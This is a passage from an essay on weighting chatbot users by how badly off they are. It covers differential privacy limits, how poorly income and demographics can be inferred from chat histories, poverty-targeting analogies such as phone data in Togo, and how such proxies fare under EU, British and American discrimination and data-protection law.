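However, badly-off groups are not necessarily small. Low-income users in a large country may number in the millions, in which case noise is no obstacle to weighting them. The difficulty is greatest for groups that are both small and badly off, such as low-income speakers of a rare language. For these groups, a developer can raise ε, collect more data with consent, or accept a rougher estimate. Raising ε weakens privacy for everyone in the dataset unless the developer limits the change to the group in question.

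### The guarantee limits what the developer releases

Differential privacy restricts what a computation releases, but not what a trusted party may see while running it. Razeghi calls that party a trusted curator. It holds the raw records, knows which user wrote each one and calculates each user's exact contribution, but releases only the noisy result. A welfare-weighting developer could hold every user's income and full history inside such a system and still satisfy the definition. The guarantee therefore does not protect users from the curator or from a thief who copies its files, and it does not establish whether the developer had any right to the information.

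The developer's decision is also an output. Suppose the developer publishes no figures and releases whichever of two updates has the better weighted result. If the results are close enough, one user's data could change which update is released, so an exact comparison is not differentially private. Adding enough noise to the comparison makes it differentially private. With weights of up to 10, each user's weighted difference between the updates lies between −10 and 10, so one user can change the average difference across n users by up to 20/n.

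For 10,000 users at ε = 1, the noise has scale 0.002. If update A is truly better by 0.01, the noise reverses the decision about 0.3% of the time. For 50 users, the scale is 0.4, and the developer picks the wrong update 39% of the time even if A is better by 0.1.

A developer can release a table of how many users have each rounded average score, with noise added to the counts, instead of a verdict. Adding or removing one user changes one count by one, so with ε = 1 the typical error is about one person per row. The developer can then apply the square root, the logarithm or any other transform to the table, and change its choice later, because processing a released table uses no more of the privacy budget. Strong priority for the worse off still makes the result sensitive to noise, since one person added by noise to the bottom row matters a great deal under −1/w. But the developer can decide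 how much priority to give after it deletes the account codes.

### Responses that only one person sees

An ordinary differential privacy guarantee applied to individual responses would defeat the purpose of welfare weights, because the system could barely distinguish between badly-off and comfortable users. Suppose a badly-off user who asks for a human adviser gets one 90% of the time and is refused 10% of the time. If how well off she is counts as private data and ε is 1, an otherwise identical but comfortable user can be refused at most 27% of the time, so he gets an adviser at least 73% of the time.

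Joint differential privacy relaxes the definition to suit this case. It requires that changing one user's data barely changes the probabilities of the results shown to everyone else, but her own result can depend on her data to any degree. If a chatbot uses Ana's circumstances only to write Ana's answer, nobody else's answer changes, and the system meets the requirement without added noise. The developer still needs to add noise if it later trains the shared model on her conversation.

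When users compete for something scarce, one person's circumstances affect what others get. If there are ten places with an adviser and the system gives them to the ten neediest applicants, Ana's arrival pushes out someone, who then learns that somebody needier has applied. The system can instead use a differentially private method to choose a cut-off, announce it to everyone, and give a place to each applicant whose need exceeds it. Ana's data then affect other people only through the noisy cut-off, while her own place depends fully on how badly off she is. Because of the noise, the cut-off might admit eight people or thirteen, so the service needs some spare capacity.

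Joint differential privacy assumes that only Ana sees her result. If her husband uses the same account, he can see that she got a place and infer that the system judged her to be badly off.

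## How well can a user's overall standing be inferred?

Linking a user's conversations does not show how well off the user is. Low interaction scores are not a reliable sign of hardship either, because rich and destitute users alike can get useless or excellent answers.

### Low scores are a poor guide to bad lives

In the earlier example, the lawyer has a lower score than the man facing eviction (1 against 9) but a higher overall standing (100 against 16). Update A would raise the lawyer's score from 1 to 2, and update B would raise the man's from 9 to 10.5.

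| How the developer values the gains | Update A (lawyer) | Update B (man facing eviction) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1 | 1.5 |
| Square root of scores | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Square root of overall standing | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Update B is better under both plain addition and proper priority weights. Weighting by scores selects update A, which helps the better-off person and brings the smaller gain, so in this case the developer would have done better with no weights.

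Low scores would still be useful if badly-off users got them much more often than other people. There is some reason to expect a gap. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, and about 3 points more likely when the task was the same. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) found that people of lower social class use chatbots less often. They may therefore get worse results because they have had less practice.

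But a gap of that size is very weak evidence about any one user. Suppose 20% of users are badly off, everyone has the same number of conversations, and 35% of badly-off users' conversations fail, compared with 30% of other people's. Badly-off users then account for 23% of failed conversations, barely more than their 20% share of all conversations.

### What else a developer can see

Most developers have other clues to a user's standing, and each of them misses somebody.

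| Clue | What it suggests | Whom it misses or misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Average living standards | Poor people in rich countries, and rich people in poor ones |
| Language | Region, and sometimes a migrant or minority background | People who write in English because they study or work in it |
| Subscription | Money to spare for software | People whose employer pays, and rich people who rarely use the system |
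| Device | Some wealth, if the user has a laptop, tablet or smartwatch | Poor people on a work or library computer, and rich people who prefer a phone |
| Writing style | Education and social class, faintly | People who dictate, paste in other people's text or write in a second language |
| Self-disclosure | Debt, illness or unemployment, in the user's own words | People who keep their troubles to themselves |
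| Stored memory | The same facts, collected over many conversations | New users, people who use temporary chats, and anyone whose life has changed since |

Country, which looks like the easiest clue to use, can mislead because chatbot users are not a cross-section of their countries. Anthropic found that people in some lower-income countries used Claude for more complex work than people in richer countries did. Anthropic suggests that the earliest adopters, who often have technical uses for the system, still dominate where few people have taken it up. A developer that gave every user in a poor country the same high weight would therefore favor many well-paid programmers.

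Payment reveals little more about a user's standing. Claude subscribers can choose the more powerful Opus models, and they do so more often for tasks from well-paid jobs. But the share of conversations using Opus rises by only 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that a job pays. The wage is also for people who usually do the task, and the person asking for help with it may earn far less.

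Self-disclosure and memory come closest to indicating a user's overall standing because they can cover health, family and grief as well as money. They are also the most uneven sources, since a developer that relies on them gives more weight to people who talk about their problems than to people with similar problems who don't mention them.

### What a model can infer from a chat history

A developer could give all of a user's conversations to a language model and ask it to estimate who the user is. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested how well this works, using complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 paid volunteers donated in February 2026. The researchers knew each donor's age, gender and country; 456 lived in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan.

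Before anything was removed, about 34.5% of the 1.24 million donated messages contained personal information, and the median user first disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. Of the messages containing personal information, a quarter concerned work or education and about 6% (2% of all messages) concerned wealth or salary.

Zaman and Garimella then tried to remove users' statements about themselves. They had Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, flag each message in which the writer stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The model's instructions included the example "I am a single mom of two." The researchers discarded the flagged messages and gave the rest to the same model, which wrote a short explanation and then its best guess for each trait.

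It is unclear whether the two researchers also removed names and places. In their introduction, they describe doing so with name-detection software, but in their methods section they use that software only to audit disclosures. This matters because someone who mentions Lahore every week is easy to place in Pakistan.

They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For a given category, precision is the share of users the model assigns to it who belong in it, and recall is the share of users belonging in it whom the model assigns to it. A perfect F1 is 1. The weighted F1 below is the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by category size.

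| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier using words, style and topics | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the language model settled on the right country or gender, it typically did so within the first 5% of the user's messages. Age typically took 70% of the messages, and even then the model barely beat the conventional classifier.

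Accuracy varied widely between groups. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It correctly identified 95% of Indian users, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 91% of the time.

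Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model took technical topics as a sign of being male, technical skill as a sign of living in the West, fluent English as a sign of living in America, and modern interests as a sign of youth. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but these patterns are consistent with the model's errors.

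If a developer gives extra weight to users from poorer countries, a Pakistani engineer mistaken for an American would lose that weight. The mistake does no harm if she is comfortable enough not to need it. A Pakistani student with good English and no money would lose the extra weight through the same mistake even though he needs it, and the developer could not tell the two cases apart.

### Income is harder to infer than country

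None of those three traits measures how well off anyone is. Income and education come closer, and Zaman and Garimella tested how well the model could infer both for 212 of the Indian donors, who had also shared their Google and YouTube histories. From the ChatGPT logs, the model's weighted F1 was 0.78 for education (three levels) and 0.56 for monthly income (four bands). From Google searches, it was 0.73 for education and 0.62 for income.

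These scores are hard to interpret because the paper gives no baseline for either trait and no breakdown by level. If 85% of the group had degrees, a program that always answered "graduate" would also score 0.78. If 69% fell into one income band, always guessing that band would score 0.56. The gender results show how much the mix of users can affect a score. The gender score rose from 0.76 in the full sample to 0.88 in the Indian group, partly because 82% of that group were men. The model still identified only 53% of the women in that group.

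Some of the signal may also have come from explicit statements. The filter's instructions did not list jobs or money as things to flag, and one example in the instructions labels a question about paying a loan as safe. A message such as "my salary is late again" could therefore have stayed in the history.

Zaman and Garimella examined why the model misjudged people's incomes from their Google searches. High earners mostly searched for ordinary things, such as directions and entertainment, so the model tended to put them in the band from 20,000 to 50,000 rupees a month. Students and people on low incomes searched for things they aspired to, such as expensive goods, professional certificates and how to register a company, so the model overestimated their incomes. Chat histories probably cause similar mistakes, since people also ask chatbots about lives they would like to have.

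The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than Llama 3.3 and might make fewer of these errors, though some might refuse the task. But no model can reliably infer a fact if the conversations contain no evidence of it. The donors were online workers who were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries, and Zaman and Garimella dropped anyone with ten or fewer messages. Light users leave the least evidence, and Bassignana and colleagues' survey suggests that many of them are worse off.

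### Social class shows faintly in prompts

That survey covered 1,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants placed themselves on a ladder from 1 to 10 according to how privileged they felt and supplied 6,482 prompts from their past chatbot use. Bassignana and colleagues called rungs 1 to 3 lower class, 4 to 7 middle class and 8 to 10 upper class.

Lower-class participants wrote longer prompts, averaging 27.0 words compared with 22.3 for the middle class and 18.4 for the upper class. Their words were also slightly more concrete, averaging 2.66 on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), compared with 2.63 for the middle class and 2.57 for the upper class. The difference in how often participants said "hello" and "thank you" was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract highlights that poorer users say them more often.

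The topics people asked about revealed more about their class. On money, lower-class participants asked how to reduce debts or find the cheapest place to live, while upper-class participants asked how long to invest and about the cryptocurrency market. All three classes asked about translation, mental health and medical problems.

Bassignana and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess people's social class from the words they used. Its macro-F1, which counts the three classes equally, was 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. People's words do carry information about their class, but the classifier closed only about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A modern language model with a person's whole history would probably do better.

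The ladder is also an imperfect measure of standing, because people tend to compare themselves with their neighbors and colleagues and to place themselves near the middle. It may still reflect circumstances that income leaves out, since someone with a decent salary, three dependents and a chronic illness can choose a low rung.

*Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) gives developers with few surveyed users a reason not to train a classifier on artificial prompts from imaginary poor and rich users. Language models that continued text from lower- and upper-class online communities reproduced the difference in style only to a limited extent. When the instructions stated the class outright, the models often exaggerated the difference, and two of them reversed it on one measure of vocabulary. A classifier trained on their output would learn a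 distorted version of how poor and rich users write.

### Poverty programs have measured these errors

Governments that pay benefits to poor households have faced the same problem for decades, and economists have checked the governments' guesses against detailed surveys. Where few people have formal wages, officials often use a proxy means test. They survey a sample of households, work out how consumption relates to visible characteristics such as family size, and use that relationship to score every other household.

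In *A poor means test?*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) assessed such tests with data from nine African countries. The standard versions helped to filter out people who were not poor, but they also excluded many who were. One cause is that a formula designed to predict consumption well on average gives predictions bunched towards the middle, so the poorest households look less poor than they are. Statistical methods focused on the poor end of the distribution generally did better.

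Survey errors can make a means test look more accurate than it is. *A very poor means test?* found that allowing for them raised the number of targeting errors by 10% to 34% when the program defined poverty by a fixed line of $1.25 a day, but the effect was small when the program targeted the poorest 30%. Priority weights depend on how well off people are in absolute terms, so a developer's situation is closer to the fixed-line case, where survey errors matter more.

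Phone records from Togo are the nearest parallel to a chatbot log. In 2020 Togo's government wanted to send emergency payments to poor people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas, but it had no register of household incomes. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, surveyed 8,915 mobile phone subscribers, trained a model to predict poverty from their phone records, and applied it to the other subscribers. There was enough money for 29% of people in those areas. The model missed 53% of the poorest 29%, while the other methods available to the government missed 59% to 78%.

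The researchers could not measure consumption by phone, so for that comparison they treated a proxy means test as the truth. They also simulated a national program using an earlier survey that did measure consumption. In the simulation, each method selected 29% of people, so the share of the poorest whom it missed equals the share of its recipients who were not among the poorest.

| Method | Share of the poorest 29% missed |
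|---|---|
| Random choice | 71% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 52% |
| Phone records | 50% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 48% |
| Index of household possessions | 46% |
| Proxy means test fitted to the same survey | 37% |

Nationwide, months of phone records were barely better than knowing where someone lived and slightly worse than knowing whether they farmed. The records helped more within the poorest cantons, where location didn't distinguish people well. By the same logic, inference from chat histories should add most when a developer compares users in the same country.

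Location can mislead in rich countries too. Health officials in England often rank neighborhoods by an index of deprivation, but 55% to 62% of the lowest-income households live outside the most deprived fifth. A developer that used postcodes in that fifth to find poor users would miss more than half of them.

Estimates also go out of date. In Togo, precision fell by 10% to 14% when the phone data or the model was about 18 months old, which removed most of the advantage over targeting by area. People's chatbot habits probably change faster than their calling habits, so a developer would have to repeat its survey often.

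Even a perfect estimate of a household's income might be wrong about the person typing, since a rich man's wife can have no money of her own. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) caution that household data may not show how individuals within the household live.

A poor proxy can still be better than none. Aiken and colleagues used a concave function of consumption to estimate total welfare under each method with a fixed budget of $4 million. Every method did better than an equal payment to everyone, as long as the program chose the number of recipients and the size of the payment well. A developer should expect weights to bring a similarly modest improvement on average, with mistakes about a great many individuals.

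### What errors do to the weights

Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 users are worse off than the rest. A proxy correctly flags 60% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the other users, making it about as accurate as the proxy means test in Togo. The developer gives flagged users a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 1.

The proxy flags 120 worse-off users and 120 better-off ones, so half of the users who get extra weight should not have it. The other 80 worse-off users get no extra weight. The average weight is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 for a worse-off user and 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.3 for a better-off one. The developer intended a ratio of 3 to 1 but gets about 1.7 to 1.

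The difference between the intended weights and the weights users actually get is enough to change decisions. Suppose one update gives 100 worse-off users one point of benefit each, and another gives 100 better-off users two points each, whether or not they are flagged. With the intended weights, the first update is worth 300 and the second 200, but with the actual weights, the first is worth 220 and the second 260.

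The developer could bring the average ratio back to 3 to 1 by raising the weight on flagged users, but that weight would have to be more than 14. Each of the 120 wrongly flagged users would then count for more than 14 times as much as each of the 80 worse-off users whom the proxy missed. No weight could raise the ratio to 4 to 1, because the proxy is only four times as likely to flag a worse-off user as a better-off one.

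A flag is less reliable when fewer users are worse off. If only 50 of the 1,000 users were worse off and the proxy's two rates stayed the same, it would flag 30 of those 50 and about 142 of the others, so more than four in five flagged users would not be worse off.

A developer comparing updates can undo some of the dilution if it knows the proxy's error rates from a survey. In the first example, half of the flagged users and about 11% of the unflagged ones are worse off. If an update raises scores by 0.5 on average among flagged users and by 0.11 among the others, the developer can infer that worse-off users gained a full point and better-off users gained nothing, then apply the intended weights to those two figures. The result is less precise than if the developer knew each user's standing, and the method assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to who benefits. The correction also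 doesn't help a system that adjusts its treatment of each user individually, because each error still affects the misjudged user.

Mistakes that fall mainly on one group break that assumption, and they skew the weights between groups as well as diluting them. Suppose women make up half of the worse-off users and half of the better-off users. The proxy makes as many mistakes as before, but it now detects hardship much more reliably among men than among women, and it wrongly flags only men.

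| Group | Users | Flagged | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse-off men | 100 | 90 | 2.8 |
| Worse-off women | 100 | 30 | 1.6 |
| Better-off men | 400 | 120 | 1.6 |
| Better-off women | 400 | 0 | 1.0 |

The proxy still correctly flags 60% of worse-off users and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. But it now flags 30% of both badly-off women and comfortable men, so a badly-off woman counts for no more, on average, than a comfortable man. Giving flagged users a higher weight would not change this, because it would raise the average weight of both groups equally.

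These figures are invented, but Zaman and Garimella found errors about as lopsided when Llama 3.3 guessed gender and age. Aiken and colleagues found that the accuracy of their phone model's rankings differed only slightly between men and women and between ethnic groups. They had trained it on a survey of the population they meant to serve, whereas Llama 3.3 had no such training and relied on stereotypes. Training on the local population may therefore make errors more even across groups. To check, a developer needs a survey with enough badly-off people from each group to calculate separate error rates, because the overall rates are the same in the two invented examples.

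## When is weighting by a proxy for disadvantage unlawful discrimination?

In the example where the proxy worked better for men, it flagged 42% of the men as worse off but only 6% of the women. If the developer used those flags to decide who speaks to a human adviser first, a woman who had to wait could complain of sex discrimination, even though the developer only wanted to help poor people and never recorded anyone's sex. A well-off man could complain of race discrimination if others went ahead of him because of a feature closely correlated with race. Whether either would win depends on the country, the characteristic, and whether the weighting harmed them.

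### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and positive action

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying, without a good enough justification, a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Positive action means favoring a disadvantaged group to make up for its disadvantage. It would often be direct discrimination if the law made no exception for it.

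A good motive does not excuse direct discrimination in Britain. In the 1980s Eastleigh council let people of state pension age swim free because it assumed that pensioners had less money. The pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, aged 61, paid 75 pence while his wife, also 61, got in free. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that this was sex discrimination. The council had used pension age as a proxy for low income, and pension age depended on sex, a protected characteristic.

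Poverty usually isn't a protected characteristic. Neither the EU's equality directives nor Britain's Equality Act lists income, and in 1973 the US Supreme Court declined to treat the poor as a group with special constitutional protection. Since 2016, France has banned discrimination against people whose economic situation makes them vulnerable, but a rich user could hardly use that ban to challenge being given less weight. A developer that asks users about their income and gives more weight to poorer users therefore runs a fairly low risk of breaking discrimination law.

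Developers rarely know users' incomes, and most of the available proxies correlate with characteristics the law protects: country with national origin, language with ethnicity, neighborhood with race, part-time work with sex, and long-term unemployment with disability.

### The EU's equality directives

EU directives set minimum standards that member states must write into national law. They leave large gaps outside employment.

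| Characteristic | At work | In goods and services, such as a chatbot subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Covered | Covered |
| Sex | Covered | Covered, except for media content, advertising and education |
| Religion, disability, age, sexual orientation | Covered | Not covered, unless national law goes further |

In its 2015 CHEZ ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether treating a district differently could be ethnic discrimination. An electricity company had mounted electricity meters on poles in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, at least 6 m above the ground, to prevent tampering. Elsewhere, the meters were at eye level. The court ruled that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents. A shopkeeper who was not Roma could also complain,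 because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbors.

In Jyske Finans (2017), a Danish lender asked a customer for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU. The court found no ethnic discrimination, since a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin. The race directive also does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. A developer that weights users by country is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that picks a neighborhood because of who lives there.

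The race directive allows positive action by letting member states keep or adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, so a company that wants to favor an ethnic group needs permission in national law.

### When a proxy counts as sensitive data

Data protection law can stop a developer from building the proxy at all by restricting the data it would use. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing sensitive data, including data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. It does not cover income, education or sex.

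A proxy can fall under Article 9 even if it mentions none of the categories listed there. The CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from the partner's name. According to the law firm Wiggin, the court held that data likely to reveal sensitive facts indirectly get the same protection as data that state them.

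Later rulings extended this. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court said that it does not matter whether the company wants the sensitive information or whether the information is correct. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the customer may be buying for someone else.

An estimate that a user is poor is not in itself sensitive data, but it probably becomes so if the developer derives it from conversations about a disability. The court does not appear to have decided whether the language a person writes in reveals ethnic origin. Writing in Romani is much stronger evidence of ethnic origin than writing in Danish. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, so a developer can ask a panel of volunteers directly about their health and background.

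The EU's AI Act contains a further exception, for detecting and correcting bias. It originally applied only to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) lists as Regulation 2026/1744, moved the exception to a new Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the legal basis. The law firm DLA Piper notes that high-risk providers must meet all of the exception's strict conditions. One condition is that they cannot detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

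Regulators and campaigners both worried about the extension. National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary. The digital rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

The exception could allow a welfare-weighting developer to check whether Romani speakers get worse answers than Bulgarian speakers, and to correct the difference if they do. A priority weight is hard to describe as correcting a bias in the system, because it counts a gain to Romani speakers more than an equal gain to Bulgarian speakers even when the answers are already equally good.

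### Is a beneficial weight a banned practice?

The AI Act also bans certain practices outright, and two of the bans sound as if they might cover welfare weights.

The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over a period of time by their social behavior or by known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to detrimental treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behavior, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. An estimate of someone's standing built from months of conversations closely resembles such a score. But using the estimate in evaluation and training doesn't lead to any particular user being treated differently, so the ban probably doesn't apply.

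A queue is a harder case, because moving Ana up when her chats mention debt makes somebody else wait longer. If that person waits because his own chats mentioned a skiing holiday, he could argue that the developer took a remark from one part of his life and used it against him in another. The developer would answer that he lost nothing he was entitled to and that there was a good reason to let needier people go first. That answer seems stronger, at least for a short wait, but no court appears to have ruled on the point.

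The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers systems that take advantage of a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to materially distort their behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Giving more weight to a poor user's interests does none of this. But the developer might also use its estimate of a user's disadvantage for other purposes, and the ban could well apply if its chatbot inferred from a user's history that she was desperate for money and steered her towards a ruinous loan.

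### Britain's Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 covers services to the public, free or paid. Under section 19, a woman whom the proxy missed would have to show that the developer applied the same rule to everyone, that the rule put women at a particular disadvantage, and that it disadvantaged her. The developer would then have to show that its rule was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Helping poor users is surely a legitimate aim, but proportionality would be harder to show. The developer would struggle to defend its proxy if another one, at a similar cost, missed far fewer women.

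Unlike the EU directive, section 158 permits anyone, including a company, to take positive action. The developer must reasonably think that people who share a protected characteristic suffer a disadvantage connected with it, have different needs, or take part in an activity at a disproportionately low rate. It may then take proportionate steps to address this. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court upheld a housing association's practice of letting its homes only to Orthodox Jewish families, against a challenge from a mother in urgent need of a home. The judges relied on the community's poverty and particular needs, and the association owned only about 1% of the social housing in the borough.

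Under a rule specific to disability, a non-disabled person in Britain cannot claim discrimination merely because someone treated disabled people better, so a developer can give disabled users extra weight without relying on section 158.

British law on inferred data is less certain than the EU's. *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (Panopticon, 2022) notes that the CJEU decided C-184/20 after the UK had left the EU. British courts may therefore consider the ruling but need not follow it.

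### Which American laws could reach an AI service?

The United States has no general federal law against discrimination in services. Whether any discrimination law applies to a chatbot depends on who runs it and for what purpose.

| Law | Who must comply | Could it reach a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution | State and local government | Yes, if a city uses one to handle benefit claims |
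| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (race, color, national origin) | Recipients of federal funding | Yes, if a funded school or hospital uses one |
| Title II of the same act (race, color, religion, national origin) | Hotels, restaurants, theaters and similar places | Doubtful: a federal court held in 2003 that AOL's chat rooms were not such a place |
| Section 1981, from 1866 (race and ethnic ancestry) | Anyone who makes contracts | Probably, where users accept terms of service |
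| California's Unruh Act (a long list) | Businesses in California | Probably |

Other statutes apply to particular uses, such as hiring, lending and housing.

Section 1981 is the main federal risk for a private developer because it applies even to companies that receive no government money. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a venture fund's contest that offered $20,000 grants to businesses owned by Black women. The court found that the contest probably violated this law, even though the fund aimed to make up for a real shortage of investment.

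The Unruh Act protects more characteristics, and in 1985 California's Supreme Court applied it to well-meant discounts for women at car washes and nightclubs, ruling against them. But in 1991 the court allowed a landlord to reject tenants whose income was less than three times the rent, because the act does not prohibit discrimination based on income. Offering better terms to poor customers is therefore legally safer for a California business than offering them to women.

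### The retreat from disparate impact

Neither the Constitution nor section 1981 prohibits unintentional discrimination. Agency regulations banned recipients of federal funding from practices with a disparate impact, but private individuals have been unable to sue under those regulations since the Supreme Court's ruling in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001). That left enforcement to the agencies, which have now largely given it up.

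In a final rule effective on 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. Thompson Coburn's *DOJ drops disparate impact liability from Title VI* traces the change to an executive order of 23 April 2025, which told agencies to deprioritize enforcing all laws "to the extent they include disparate-impact liability". The Department of Transportation made matching changes. The Education Department followed in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and so did the health department (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

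Consumer regulators have done the same. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission announced on 7 August 2026 that it would not pursue disparate-impact claims, while 14 state attorneys general reaffirmed that they would. Under a credit rule in force since 21 July 2026, the federal lending statute does not cover disparate impact. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, a form of positive action in which lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that two organizations sued in Massachusetts in October to overturn the rule. Perera's *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (2026) describes a separate challenge in Washington.

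Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. In the example with the flawed proxy, the women's rate was one-seventh of the men's. On 16 October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission submitted for review a rule that would withdraw its guidance on such tests, but workers could still sue under the statute, as National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* points out.

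After these changes, a woman whom a carelessly chosen proxy missed has little prospect of federal help unless she can show intent or her case concerns a job or perhaps housing. But the comfortable man who says the developer chose its proxy because of race is alleging intentional discrimination, which federal agencies are keen to pursue.

### Can a neutral criterion be intentional discrimination?

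In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not consider applicants' race as such in admissions. The Court did not decide whether an institution may use criteria that do not mention race if it chose them partly for their racial effect.

The leading case on such criteria concerns Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. LCW's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines To Hear Case On Admissions Policy* (2024) describes how the school, where most students were Asian American, changed its admissions in 2020 to diversify. It dropped the application fee and divided most places among the district's middle schools in proportion to their size. Asian Americans' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%.

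A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023. It found no unlawful disparate impact, since Asian Americans made up about 49% of applicants and received 54% of the offers. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, arguing that the appeals court's reasoning would make intentional discrimination constitutional "so long as it is not too severe" (Alito, 2024; also quoted in Education Week, 2024). A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits, so the appeals court's decision binds only federal courts in five states, and the question is still open nationally.

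The executive branch has taken Alito's side. Under the Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), a neutral criterion is legally problematic if an organization selects it because it correlates with a protected characteristic, or uses it with the intent to help or harm people because of that characteristic. Its examples include recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial composition. Financial hardship is an acceptable criterion if applied "without regard to protected characteristics or demographic goals".

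On this view, the same neighborhood index can be lawful for one developer and unlawful for another, depending on why each chose it. A developer would be fairly safe if it picked the index because it predicts poverty and kept the tests that showed this, but not if its staff wrote in emails that the index was a convenient way to reach Black users.

The guidance is not law. The department calls its best practices non-binding suggestions, and a group of civil rights organizations replied in *What You Need to Know* (Advancing Justice – AAJC, 2025) that courts ultimately decide what the statutes mean. The guidance still matters to anyone with federal funding because *Eliminating Funding of Unlawful Discrimination* (Vought, 2025) instructed federal agencies to follow it.

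Courts have not settled the matter in later cases about diversity programs either. In August 2025 a judge struck down separate guidance from the Education Department (PBS, *Judge strikes down Education Department guidance against school diversity programs*). In February 2026 an appeals court let agencies enforce key parts of the president's orders against such programs (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Anti-DEI Orders to Proceed as Appeals Court Ends Block*, 2026). The appeals court considered the orders as written and did not decide whether any particular proxy was lawful.

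### Vaccines by neighborhood, treatments by race

American states faced a choice between these kinds of proxy during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to ration first vaccines and then treatments.

In March 2021 California began reserving 40% of its vaccine doses for the quarter of its population living in the most disadvantaged postcodes. It identified these postcodes mainly with the Healthy Places Index, which scores neighborhoods on measures such as income, education, housing and transport, but not race. These areas had suffered about 40% of the state's cases and deaths. If the other 60% of doses went to the remaining three-quarters of the population, the disadvantaged areas got twice as many doses per person as the rest of the state (40/25 against 60/75), which amounts to giving those places a weight of two.

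The index had the errors expected of any area-based measure. California had also tried giving access codes to community groups in hard-hit Black and Latino neighborhoods, but some codes reached wealthier outsiders, who used them to book appointments.

Unlike the Area Deprivation Index, the federal Social Vulnerability Index included the share of residents from racial and ethnic minorities. The National Academies had recommended using the Social Vulnerability Index to reserve a tenth of the vaccine supply. No court appears to have ruled on the use of any of these indices to allocate vaccines.

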